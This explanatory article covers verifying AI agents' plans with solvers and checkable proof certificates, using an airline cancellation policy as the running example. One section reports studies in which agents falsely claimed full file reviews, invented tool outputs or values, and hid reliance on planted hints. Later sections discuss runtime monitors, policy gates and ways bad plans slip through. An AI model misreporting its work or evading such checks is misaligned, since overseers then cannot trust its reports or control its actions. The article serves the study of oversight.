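# Solvers with checkable proofs as a way to verify the plans of AI agents

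## How an agent's plan is passed through a solver and a checker

A solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical constraints. Some solvers also return a proof of their answer, which a much smaller program can check. Researchers have begun to apply tools of this kind to AI agents. The idea is to translate an agent's plan into logic, have a solver prove that the plan breaks no rule, and check the proof before the agent acts. The person responsible for the agent would then not need to trust the AI model or the solver, but would still have to trust several other things, which are the source of most of the difficulty.

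### Agents, tool calls and plans

A language model produces text, and it becomes an agent when a surrounding program acts on some of that text. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model with a set of tools, which are outside programs it can call, and an environment, such as an airline's database, which the tools read or change. A tool call is a structured request to one of these programs, such as "cancel reservation" with the argument RES123. The agent works in a loop. At each step, according to *MCAIR* (2026), the model receives the user's instruction and its own earlier reasoning, actions and observations, then generates new reasoning and an action. The surrounding program carries out the action, adds the result to the record of earlier steps and calls the model again.

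A plan fixes some of these actions in advance. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes a loose plan, which breaks the goal into steps, from a chain of tool calls, which gives a tool, its arguments and a rationale for each call. A loose plan is too vague for a solver, and a fixed chain is too rigid for most work because the agent seldom knows beforehand what a lookup will return. He et al. therefore write plans as flowcharts. Each box is a stage, each arrow carries at most one action, and a condition called a guard determines when the agent may follow the arrow. For a customer who wants to cancel a reservation, the plan might look up the booking, compute its age, cancel if it is at most 24 hours old, and otherwise decline.

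Asking a model whether its plan follows the rules is unreliable, because models often give false accounts of their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review collections of files and compared their final reports with the recorded tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates don't apply to agent work in general, but the prompts didn't push the models to lie. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button and then claimed to see a payment confirmation that wasn't in the tool's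 output.

Some of this is easy to fix. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases. The same paper reports that adding one sentence to the prompt cut such dishonesty by an order of magnitude.

Those are reports after the fact, whereas a plan concerns the future. The nearest evidence is about the reasoning that models write before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found that when models trained to reason in writing relied on a planted hint, they disclosed it less than 20% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, as well as actions that a reader could not have predicted from the reasoning. The overseer's confidence therefore has to rest on the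 plan itself and on a way to work out what it permits without relying on the model, although these findings don't show that models usually misdescribe their plans.

### Certificates and checkers

Suppose someone says that 8,051 is not a prime number. A doubter could check this by trying one divisor after another. If the speaker adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the doubter can confirm the claim with a single multiplication, whether the factors came from a clever method, a lucky guess or an untrustworthy source.

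When a program finds two factors of a number, the factors are a certificate, which is data returned with an answer that lets another program confirm the answer without repeating the search. The program that multiplies the factors to confirm the answer is the checker. In logic, a solver does the search. A SAT solver handles variables that are true or false, and an SMT solver also handles other types of data, such as numbers and arrays.

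The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. In the example, it consists of the multiplication routine, the computer that runs it, and the doubter's understanding of why a product of two smaller whole numbers cannot be prime. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) insist that, as well as the checker being simple, it must be easy for the user to understand why an accepted certificate proves the answer. The user does not need to understand how the solver found the certificate or why one exists.

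A system is sound if it accepts nothing false, and complete if it can establish everything true. A checker that rejected every certificate would be sound but not complete. An unsound system can let a bad plan through with a proof attached, while an incomplete one can hold up a good plan. Certificates protect against the first failure, so a solver that gives up or returns an invalid proof only wastes time.

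The factoring example is an easy case because the factors exist and the solver can show them. A plan is safe if no run of it breaks a rule, so the solver has to show that something does not exist. Negative answers like this can also have short certificates. One example in the survey by McConnell and colleagues amounts to seating guests at two tables so that no two who have quarrelled sit together. If a seating exists, it is the certificate. If none exists, the solver can point to a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring must alternate between the tables, so with an odd number the first and last end up at the same table, although they have quarrelled. General logical constraints have no certificate this simple, so the solver has to write out its reasoning in a proof format, sometimes at great length.

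Another of their examples, which matters more for agents, is a program that looks up a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving the list. If the name is missing, the program returns a certificate consisting of the two neighbouring entries between which the name would have stood. This certificate proves that the name is absent only if the list really is in alphabetical order, which the checker does not test because it would have to read the whole list. In their notation, with input *x*, output *y*, a precondition φ on the input and a postcondition ψ, an accepted certificate establishes "φ(*x*) is false or ψ(*x*, *y*) is true". A certificate for an agent's plan has the same conditional form, with the precondition that the tools behave as described.

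### Where the idea comes from

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Blum and Kannan started the theory of checking a program's answer on a given input instead of proving the program correct for all inputs. Their checkers work on ordinary programs that return no certificate. A checker may rerun the program on other inputs, and it uses randomness to reject a wrong answer with high probability. These checkers can be complicated, and McConnell and colleagues object that there is then little reason to assume they are correct.

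A certifying algorithm must show that its answer is correct by returning a certificate that a second program, the checker, can verify. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to think programs should do this after a bug in the part of their software library, LEDA, that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossings. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recounts that, from about 1995, LEDA's developers reimplemented its algorithms to return certificates. At first they argued that the checkers were so simple that anyone could see they were correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) replaced that argument with formal proofs that a checker accepts exactly the valid certificates.

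The closest predecessor of certified agent plans is proof-carrying code, which Necula presented in full in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The receiver of a program publishes a safety policy, an untrusted sender supplies machine code with a proof that the code follows the policy, and a short validator on the receiver's computer checks the proof. Once the proof passes, the code can run repeatedly without further checks. If someone tampers with the code and proof and validation still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. In Necula's case study, the code was a hand-optimized routine that adds up the numbers in a list, and the proof showed that it would read only memory it was allowed to read.

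In Necula's design, the receiver uses the code it has received to compute the logical statement that needs a proof. Otherwise the sender could attach a valid proof of something else. An agent's overseer needs the same precaution, because if the model supplied both the plan and its translation into logic, a valid certificate might apply to a different plan. Necula's receiver also had two advantages that an agent's overseer lacks. The processor executed the same code that came with the proof, and the policy dealt with registers and memory addresses, which behave in well-defined ways and are easier to specify precisely than customers and refunds.

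### From intent to execution

An airline, for example, may not want its agent to cancel trips that passengers have already begun. Someone writes this intent down as a policy that the agent must check the flown status before cancelling. This step requires trust in the policy's author, because if the written rule omits a case that management had in mind, no later step restores it.

The policy then becomes a specification, the formal statement of what a plan must or must not do. He and colleagues express the airline's rule as a formula over the record of tool calls. The formula requires that every call that cancels a reservation come after a call that checked the same reservation and returned that no flight on it had been flown. A language model drafts these formulas, a practice known as autoformalization, and people go through the policy clause by clause to correct and complete them, so the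 correctness of the specification depends on these reviewers. The work took a few hours for each of three test domains and produced between 24 and 41 formulas per domain. When the team later audited its results, it still found wrong and missing formulas.

A program next encodes the plan, tools and specification by translating them into the solver's language. It represents each tool as a contract, which for a payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number in return. The contracts make up the world model, the formal description of how actions change the environment. The program moves through the flowchart and keeps a formula for each stage that covers all the situations in which the agent could arrive there. To get from one stage to the next, it adds the guard on the arrow and whatever the contract guarantees about the tool's result. Where several arrows meet,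 it joins their formulas with "or". It also numbers the calls, so that "earlier" becomes a comparison of two numbers. The solver must then determine whether any values satisfy all these constraints but break the rule.

Both the translator and the contracts belong to the trusted base. Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) describe *ProofSketcher*, a design for mathematical proofs whose trusted base includes the proof-checking kernel and the certificate checker but not the language model or the solvers. They acknowledge that it also includes the translation into the solver's format, which they call a common source of subtle unsoundness.

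When asked whether any run of the cancellation plan described earlier can break the rule, the solver answers yes, because the plan checks the age of the booking but not whether a flight has been flown. The certificate for this answer is the rule-breaking run itself, which anyone can trace through the flowchart. Once the model adds the missing check, no such run exists, so the answer becomes no and the certificate must be a proof. If a checker accepts the proof, the overseer doesn't need to trust the solver, but must still trust the checker, the machine it runs on, and the match between the question in the proof and the one the translator produced. He et al. instead rely on the verdict of Dafny, an automated program verifier, and describe no certificate for a separate checker to confirm, so their approach still requires trust in Dafny and the solver it uses.

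The proof is about the plan, but the model may depart from the plan when carrying it out. In the normal mode of *Soteria*, the model can still choose any tool, so a monitor checks every call against the specification before the tool runs and then compares the result with the tool's contract. If the result violates the contract, the system aborts the task, because the proof assumed that the contract was true. This last step requires trusting the monitor and the records it reads.

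### Who writes the plan, and what gets checked

People speak of "formally verified" agents for at least three arrangements, and a certificate means something different in each.

A solver can find the plan. In LLM+P, a 2023 system that He and colleagues discuss, the language model passes the task to a classical planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The plan is its own certificate, since a checker can replay it in the world model and test whether it reaches the goal. This check can still miss mistakes in the formal statement of the problem.

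Alternatively, the model writes the plan and a solver checks it, as in *Soteria*. The proof then has to cover more, because it must include every branch the agent might take, even those that depend on results not yet known.

A policy gate is a program that admits or blocks each tool call according to formal rules, without examining the agent's plan. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes one written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The gate lets a call through only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no needed data is missing. It takes its facts from the company's records, so a statement in the model's output that the customer has agreed cannot satisfy a rule. When the policy was built, Lean checked proofs that the gate decides every case according to the formal meaning of its rules. The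 gate constructs no new proof when a call arrives. The guarantee covers only the gate, and it holds as long as the records are accurate and every consequential call passes through it.

In one of He and colleagues' test domains, the agent must read a file back after writing it. A gate can check that the write is allowed but not that the read will follow, whereas a check of the whole plan can establish that every successful path includes the read. But a gate still works when the agent has no plan or has abandoned it, which is why *Soteria* has its monitor as well.

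Certificates were invented to check one step between intent and execution, the step from an encoded question to its answer. Proposals for AI with proven guarantees need every step to be correct. Which steps does a certificate actually secure, and how often do the others fail?

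## What a checked certificate proves about a plan

A program can simulate a plan to confirm that it reaches its goal. Researchers in automated planning do this routinely, mostly in a formalism called STRIPS, where a state is the set of facts that hold at some moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, a list of facts it makes true, and a list of facts it makes false. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which means removing the deleted facts and then adding the new ones. A validator starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions in turn, updates the state, and checks whether the goal holds at the end. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) lists several such validators, including one that Abdulaziz and Lammich formally verified.

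A STRIPS plan has only one run, but an agent's plan branches on what the tools return. Each yes-or-no result can double the number of runs, so twenty results allow about a million. The overseer wants to know that none of these runs does harm, and simulating them one at a time soon becomes impractical. Instead, the translator writes a formula whose solutions are the harmful runs, and the solver must prove that the formula has no solution.

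### Checking a cancellation plan by hand

The airline forbids cancelling a trip that has begun. In one version of the earlier cancellation plan, the lookup returns two results, *x*, which is true if the booking is at most 24 hours old, and *y*, which is true if the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The agent cancels if *x* is true. Otherwise it declines, and if *y* is true it also explains the rules for partly used tickets.

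SAT solvers take their input as clauses. A clause is a list of literals (variables or negated variables) joined by "or", so at least one of them must be true. The formula for a forbidden cancellation has four clauses, each of which excludes one combination of results:

| Clause | Case it excludes | Why no forbidden cancellation happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *x* or *y* | Old booking, nothing flown | The plan declines |
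| 2. *x* or not *y* | Old booking, partly flown | The plan declines |
| 3. not *x* or *y* | Recent booking, nothing flown | The plan cancels, but the rule allows it |
| 4. not *x* or not *y* | Recent booking, partly flown | The lookup tool's contract guarantees that this case never arises |

Clause 1, for example, is false only if *x* and *y* are both false. Clause 4 depends on the tool's contract, whose author assumed that nobody flies within a day of booking.

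The solver's certificate has two lines, the clause "*x*" and then the empty clause. The empty clause contains no literals, so no assignment of values can make it true, and any formula that implies it has no solution.

The checker tests each line by reverse unit propagation, or RUP. It assumes that the new clause is false and looks for an existing clause in which all literals but one are false. The remaining literal must then be true. The checker repeats this step, called unit propagation, until some clause has only false literals. This conflict rules out the assumption, so the new clause follows from the existing ones.

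For the first line, the checker assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false. So *x* must be true in any harmful run, and the checker adds "*x*" as clause 5. The second line needs no assumption. Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 makes *y* true, and both literals of clause 4 are then false. The four clauses contradict each other, so no harmful run exists. Philipp (2026) introduces the technique with the same clauses and steps in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.

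If the plan also cancelled old, partly flown bookings, the translator would not produce clause 2. The certificate's first step would then fail, because assuming *x* false forces *y* true but leads to no contradiction, and the checker would reject the certificate. The solver would find that *x* false and *y* true satisfies the other three clauses. This solution describes the harmful run, in which a customer with an old booking has flown the first leg and the agent cancels the trip.

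Suppose the plan is as first described, but the guarantee about the tool in clause 4 is false. A passenger books at eight in the morning, flies at noon, and asks in the evening to cancel the return flight. The lookup returns *x* and *y* both true, and the agent makes the forbidden cancellation. The certificate is still valid because the checker works only with the clauses it receives. If the translator had left out clause 4, the solver would have found this run.

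A self-contradictory world model is worse, because every plan then gets a valid certificate. If the contracts imply that a refund is both positive and zero, for example, the formula has no solution whatever the plan does. The overseer can check for this by dropping the requirement that the run be harmful and having the solver search for any run. If there is none, the contracts contradict each other or the plan cannot run. This test would not catch clause 4, which is false but consistent.

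### What DRAT and LRAT add

RUP can only add clauses that follow from the formula. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) notes that modern SAT solvers use several techniques that go beyond this. The DRAT proof format therefore allows a more permissive step called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). It also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs. The checker doesn't have to verify deletions, because removing a clause cannot eliminate a solution.

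In a RAT step, the solver adds a clause *C* and picks one of its literals, *l*. For every existing clause *D* that contains "not *l*", the checker joins *C* to the rest of *D* and tests the result by RUP. If all these tests succeed and the formula had a solution before, it still has one after *C* is added. This is because if a solution makes *C* false, changing the value of *l* makes *C* true. Only clauses containing "not *l*" could become false as a result, and the tests guarantee that each of them has another true literal.

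The clause "*x*" in the cancellation example was true of every harmful run. A clause added by a RAT step may be false of some harmful runs, because the step guarantees only that at least one solution remains if there were any. An auditor can therefore rely on the last line of a DRAT proof but should not read the earlier lines as facts about the plan.

Checking DRAT can be slow. According to Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, a checker may have to propagate thousands of unit clauses to test a single line, and most of the cost lies in finding them. Their format, LRAT, adds hints that name the clauses to use, in order. With *x* as variable 1 and *y* as variable 2, the certificate for the cancellation plan is:

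```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line introduces clause 5, which consists of variable 1. A zero ends the clause, and the hints direct the checker to clauses 1 and 2. The second line introduces clause 6, which is empty, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. The checker follows the hints and searches for nothing, so it can be simple enough to verify formally. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two verified checkers, one in Coq (now called Rocq) and one in ACL2. The theorem for the Coq checker has this form:

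*for every formula F and every source of hints O, if the checker accepts F with O, then F has no solution.*

Nobody needs to trust the solver, because the guarantee holds for every source of hints. In this design, an unverified program even rewrites the solver's DRAT proof as LRAT before the verified checker reads it. If that program happens to turn a faulty proof into a valid one, the valid proof still establishes the result.

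*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) counts the compiler that turns the checker into machine code as part of the trusted base, because a compiler fault could lead to a false theorem.

Agent plans also involve amounts and dates, so checking them needs an SMT solver. The solver treats a comparison like "refund > 0" as a true/false variable and adds clauses that hold because of arithmetic, such as that a refund cannot be both positive and negative. The certificate must justify those clauses too. For linear inequalities, it is enough to list a multiplier for each inequality so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. For example, if a harmful run would need a refund of at least 300, a voucher of at least 250 and a total of at most 500, multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives 550 ≤ 500, so the three conditions cannot all hold.

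SMT certificates are harder to produce than SAT certificates because they must also account for how the solver rewrites its input before solving. Philipp extended the SMT solver z3 to produce certificates and had AI agents build verified checkers for them. The resulting system certified all 3,726 queries that arose in verifying 20 Rust packages. The same approach could in principle remove the need to trust the solver in a system like *Soteria*, which relies on a program verifier's verdict.

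### Plans that loop

The formula for the cancellation plan covers one booking. Suppose the agent works through a queue of requests of unknown length. For each request, it looks up the booking, sets a flag *c* if the passenger has flown no part of the trip, and cancels only if *c* is set. If the plan doesn't clear *c* between bookings, one unflown trip leaves it set, and the agent then cancels the next trip even if the passenger has flown half of it. The solver could search for harmful runs up to a fixed number of bookings if the formula had a separate copy of the variables for each step. A limit of one booking would miss this fault, and any fixed limit would miss faults that first appear beyond it.

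Proofs about runs of any length use an inductive invariant, a property φ of states that meets these conditions:

- φ holds in the initial state.
- If φ holds in a state, it still holds after any single step.
- If φ holds, the agent is not doing harm.

The initial state has the property and every step preserves it, so every state the agent can reach has it. For the corrected plan, φ could be "if *c* is set, the passenger has flown no part of the current trip". At the start, *c* is clear. A lookup sets it only for an unflown trip, and moving to the next booking clears it. Since the agent cancels only when *c* is set, it never cancels a partly flown trip. The second condition fails for the faulty plan because the agent can move from an unflown trip to a partly flown one with *c* still set. Each condition concerns at most two consecutive states, so the solver can prove it with the kind of certificate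 described above.

Finding φ is the hard part, because the obvious choice often doesn't work. "No forbidden cancellation has happened so far" is true throughout every run of the corrected plan, but it isn't inductive. It permits a state in which *c* is set for a partly flown trip, and the next step from that state would be a forbidden cancellation. The agent never reaches that state, but checking single steps doesn't show this. The solver has to find a stronger property that excludes the state. It can use any method, since the checker tests only the result.

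The second condition covers only the steps in the world model. If the model has no step for departures and the flight departs between the lookup and the cancellation, the agent cancels a trip that has already begun, even though the proof is still valid.

### Certificates that no plan exists

Planning researchers use invariants to prove that a goal is unreachable. Their inductive certificate is a set of states that includes the initial state but no goal state, and no action leads out of the set. Helmert and Schindler (2026) explain in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* that proving a planning task unsolvable corresponds to verifying a safety property, with a plan as the counterexample.

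An overseer can make the harmful outcome the planner's "goal". A certificate that no plan reaches this goal then covers every sequence of tool calls in the planning model, whether or not the agent keeps to its stated plan. This is a much stronger claim than that one plan is safe. It will be false for most useful sets of tools, since an agent that can cancel bookings can cancel the wrong one. It could still be true of the tools combined with a policy gate that blocks the dangerous calls.

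An inductive certificate exists for every unsolvable task, because the set of all reachable states always qualifies. That set may be extremely large, so the planner has to describe it compactly, and every compact notation makes some operations slow. For example, Horn formulas, a restricted kind of logical formula, are harder to negate than decision diagrams. Planners often rule out different states for different reasons, each best expressed in its own notation, so merging everything into one set can be impractical.

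Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert developed a proof system that lets a planner combine such arguments. It works by identifying dead states, which no successful plan passes through. A set is dead if all its states are. According to Nicodemus, the rules say that the empty set is dead, as are the union of two dead sets and any subset of a dead set. Another rule applies when every action from a set *S* leads either back into *S* or into a set already known to be dead. If the goal states in *S* are also dead (usually because there are none), then all of *S* is dead, because a plan that entered *S* could never succeed. If the proof shows that the initial state is dead, or that every goal state is, the task is unsolvable. The validator can check these rules by matching patterns, and needs real computation only for the basic claims that one set of states or actions lies inside another.

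Nicodemus formalized the system in Lean 4 and proved it sound and complete, but did not finish the validator. It still lacks the code for representing sets of states, so it cannot yet check real certificates. The work also uncovered a critical bug in the existing C++ validator.

### Certificates that no plan is cheaper

A customer may ask an agent for the cheapest route, and simulating the agent's proposal confirms its price but not that it is the cheapest. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, certify the missing half with an invariant φ(*s*, *c*) over pairs of a state *s* and the cost *c* of reaching it. To show that no plan costs less than *B*, a certificate must prove three statements:

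- φ(*I*, 0) holds, where *I* is the initial state.
- If φ(*s*, *c*) holds and an available action *a* keeps the cost below *B*, then φ holds for the next state and the cost *c* + cost(*a*).
- If φ(*s*, *c*) holds and *s* is a goal state, then *c* ≥ *B*.

Suppose a direct flight from Oslo to Rome costs 150, while flying via Berlin costs 70 for the first leg and 60 for the second. Let φ be the property that a traveller starting in Oslo has spent a total of at least 0 when in Oslo, at least 70 when in Berlin and at least 130 when in Rome. φ holds at the start, and every flight preserves it, because the first leg brings the total to at least 70, the second brings it to at least 130, and the direct flight costs 150. So no route to Rome in the model costs less than 130, which proves that the route via Berlin is optimal. If the model omitted a cheaper fare, the conclusion could be false in reality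 even though the certificate would still be valid for the model.

The proofs use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities such as 2*x* + 3*y* + *z* ≥ 4 over variables that are 0 or 1. A clause is the special case where every coefficient and the bound are 1. RUP also works for these constraints, and they can express sums of costs directly. The verifier checks that the constraints in the certificate encode the original planning task, and it takes the plan's cost from a separate validator. Necula took the same precaution with machine code. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an Isabelle formalization written largely by AI models, confirms that a valid certificate implies the bound.

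Dold and colleagues show how A\*, a standard search algorithm guided by estimates of the remaining distance to the goal, can write such certificates as it runs. They argue that this slows the search by at most a constant factor, but they did not measure the slowdown. According to Nicodemus, nobody had implemented the method by January 2026.

### What certificates cost

VeriPB, the proof checker Dold and colleagues have in mind, has been tested on other optimization problems. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports results for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible. Writing the proof made the solver 19% slower in the median case, but more than 4.6 times slower on a tenth of the problems. Checking took 43 times as long as solving. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025),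 writing proofs caused a median slowdown of 10.7%, and checking took about six times as long as solving. The checker finished 712 of the 741 problems solved with proofs within ten hours each. For an overseer who wants a verdict before each action, checking the proof would probably add much more delay than writing it.

Certificates have worked better in hardware verification. When the field's main competition made them mandatory, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found them compact and quick to verify, as they report in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*. These certificates contain an invariant but no proof that it meets the required conditions, so the validator has to check this with a SAT solver. Helmert and Schindler note that this is a hard problem in the worst case, whereas a checker can verify Dold and colleagues' certificates in time polynomial in their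 length. Leaving out the proof shortens the certificate, but it also means that a solver must again be trusted, unless that solver writes proofs of its own.

The deeper problem is that proofs can be very long. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ combinations of values, and for some formulas, no proof of a given kind is much shorter than checking a large share of those combinations one by one. A standard example is the claim that *n* + 1 meetings cannot each have their own room if there are only *n* rooms. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the rule underlying RUP, needs exponentially long proofs of this. RAT steps allow short proofs because they can introduce new variables that stand for useful intermediate facts. But no format can have short, quickly checkable certificates for every formula without a solution unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and most complexity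 theorists believe they are not.

Planning is harder still. A solution to a SAT problem is always short because it gives one value per variable, but a plan can be exponentially longer than the description of its task. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, which is over a billion for thirty discs. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. If every unsolvable planning task had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, NP would equal PSPACE, which would be even more surprising than NP equalling coNP. A translator can turn planning into SAT only by fixing the number of steps in advance. That is enough for a flowchart without loops, because no run can take more steps than the longest path.

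These are worst cases, and people do check very large proofs. Szeider imported 174 terabytes of certificates into Lean for a single geometry problem by checking them as the solver wrote them. The memory this method needs depends on how many clauses are in use at once, so checking a certificate of about 500 gigabytes needed less than four gigabytes of memory. Checking a plan against a refund policy with a few dozen rules should need far less, unless the plan has long loops or many interacting quantities.

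When the solver runs out of time, the overseer has neither a harmful run nor a proof that none exists. The plan may be safe but have a proof that takes too long to write down, or it may be harmful in a way the solver had not yet found. An hour of fruitless search might be weak evidence of safety, but if the overseer accepts plans after a timeout, an agent can get a bad plan through by making it complicated. The overseer therefore has to reject any plan that times out, even though this blocks some good plans. Proof logging can block more of them. In the MaxSAT experiments, the solver with logging failed on six of the 701 problems it had solved without it.

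### The guarantee as a conditional

Philipp's definition of a certified result is a conditional: the property holds for the input as a trusted parser reads it, relative to a fixed specification, given a published list of everything that remains trusted. A result of "not certified" carries no claim at all. For an agent's plan, the full conditional is that no execution of the plan does what the overseer wants to prevent, *if*:

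1. the checker accepts only valid certificates, and the compiler, the machine and the code that reports the verdict work correctly;
2. the formula that the checker read is the one the translator produced from this plan;
3. every run in the world model that follows the plan and breaks the specification is a solution of that formula;
4. the starting facts are true, the tools return only what their contracts permit, and nothing outside the model changes the relevant facts during the run;
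5. the agent takes only the steps that the plan allows; and
6. everything the overseer wants to prevent breaks the specification.

If all of these premises hold, no execution of the plan does harm. A harmful execution would be a run in the world model that breaks the specification, and therefore a solution of the formula, but the certificate proves that the formula has no solutions. If any premise fails, the plan may still be safe, but the certificate no longer shows it.

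Even the first premise covers more than the checker's logic. Philipp describes an earlier version of a checker in which swapping two exit commands made it print "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The altered program still passed formal verification. In the current design, verification also covers the code that chooses which verdict to print.

The encoding must include every harmful run. It may also include runs that could never happen, which at worst causes a false alarm. A common danger is that a shortcut meant to speed up the search leaves out a harmful run. *The Refutation Gap* (2026), on finding the smallest program for a task, acknowledges that its encoding uses a symmetry argument to discard some candidates, and that the DRAT proof does not certify this argument. Szeider recommends writing the encoding in Lean and proving it correct there, so that a mistake makes the proof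 fail instead of producing a true theorem about the wrong formula.

A monitor can test some of the remaining premises while the agent works. In the cancellation example, it would stop the agent as soon as the lookup showed a recent booking that was already partly flown. It could not detect the error if the lookup wrongly showed that the passenger had not flown, because that answer fits the contract. It also cannot test whether breaking the specification covers everything the overseer wants to prevent, because it checks only against the specification. Szeider's method likewise relies on people to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

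## What a specification leaves out

Supporters and critics of formal proof agree that a certificate does not protect against harms the specification omits, but they disagree about how much a specification can cover.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that people need to understand only the specification and the program that verifies the proof, even though the AI system itself may be far too complicated for them to understand. The AI can find the proof, and the check doesn't depend on the AI's honesty or intelligence. Their example verifier, for the formal mathematics language Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python.

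Some specifications are much harder to write than others. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" are complex, and they recommend starting with easier ones, such as requiring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated system that studied a neural network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. Addition has an agreed definition, which made correctness easier to specify. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

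*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, either with a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

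"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades specifications and verification methods by how much safety they would provide. A formal proof reaches at least level 9 out of 10 on the verification scale. A hand-written rule for a limited property, such as the airline's rule about flown trips, reaches only level 3 out of 7 on the specification scale. Level 7 is a specification of everything people might want in every context. An agent's plan can therefore have nearly the best possible verification but a fairly weak specification.

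The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In early 2024, it planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work and build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. It later dropped a plan to fund specialized machine learning. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

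In *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann (2026), writes that she moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is funding teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each system. Such attacks are a useful test of a specification because an attacker can exploit anything its author forgot to specify.

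Like the critics, Ammann expects that as proof search grows, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is paying for tools that help people audit both.

### Proofs without readers

Doubts about specifications are much older than these proposals. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs would never create the trust in software that they create in mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, build on it and find mistakes in the process. Nobody would do this for thousands of lines of formulas about a billing program. De Millo and colleagues added that real programs keep changing, that their specifications are complicated, and that verifying textbook algorithms doesn't lead gradually to verifying large systems.

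Checkers have largely resolved the complaint about unread proofs. For example, nobody needs to read the certificates that Szeider imported into Lean. Changes to a plan are also less of an obstacle, because a solver can produce a new certificate each time. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year. He thought that it made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, and that it offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing in it naively.

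The complaint about specifications has held up better, because no checker can compare a formula with what people want. The 1977 version of the paper opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser: if someone offers a precise definition to replace a vague intuition, how can they show that the two are the same? Engineers recognize this as a separate job from verification, and a certificate contributes only to verification. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the system meet people's needs.

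Validating a specification still needs the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, in which people read it, argue about it and try it on difficult cases. Mathematicians may spend years on an important theorem, but the reviewers of *Soteria*'s rules had a few hours per domain and missed some errors.

Some specification errors are mistranslations, where a rule is right in words but wrong as a formula. Even a perfectly translated specification can omit a harm, rely on a false world model, use a concept that nobody can define, or leave the agent too much choice.

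### A harm nobody listed

Four friends share one reservation. One of them falls ill and asks the airline's agent to cancel, and the agent plans to cancel all four seats. The booking is two hours old and nobody has flown, so the plan satisfies every rule, the certificate is valid, and the agent cancels the seats. The policy's writers had considered refunds and flown trips, but not the other three passengers.

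Adding a rule about shared reservations would fix this case but not the next one. A more general remedy is to list what the agent may change instead of what it may not. If a plan may alter only the seat of the person asking, the solver will reject the plan that cancels four seats, even though nobody thought of the friends. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions conservative, meaning sufficient for safety but not necessary. Under this one, the agent can no longer cancel a family's booking at a parent's request.

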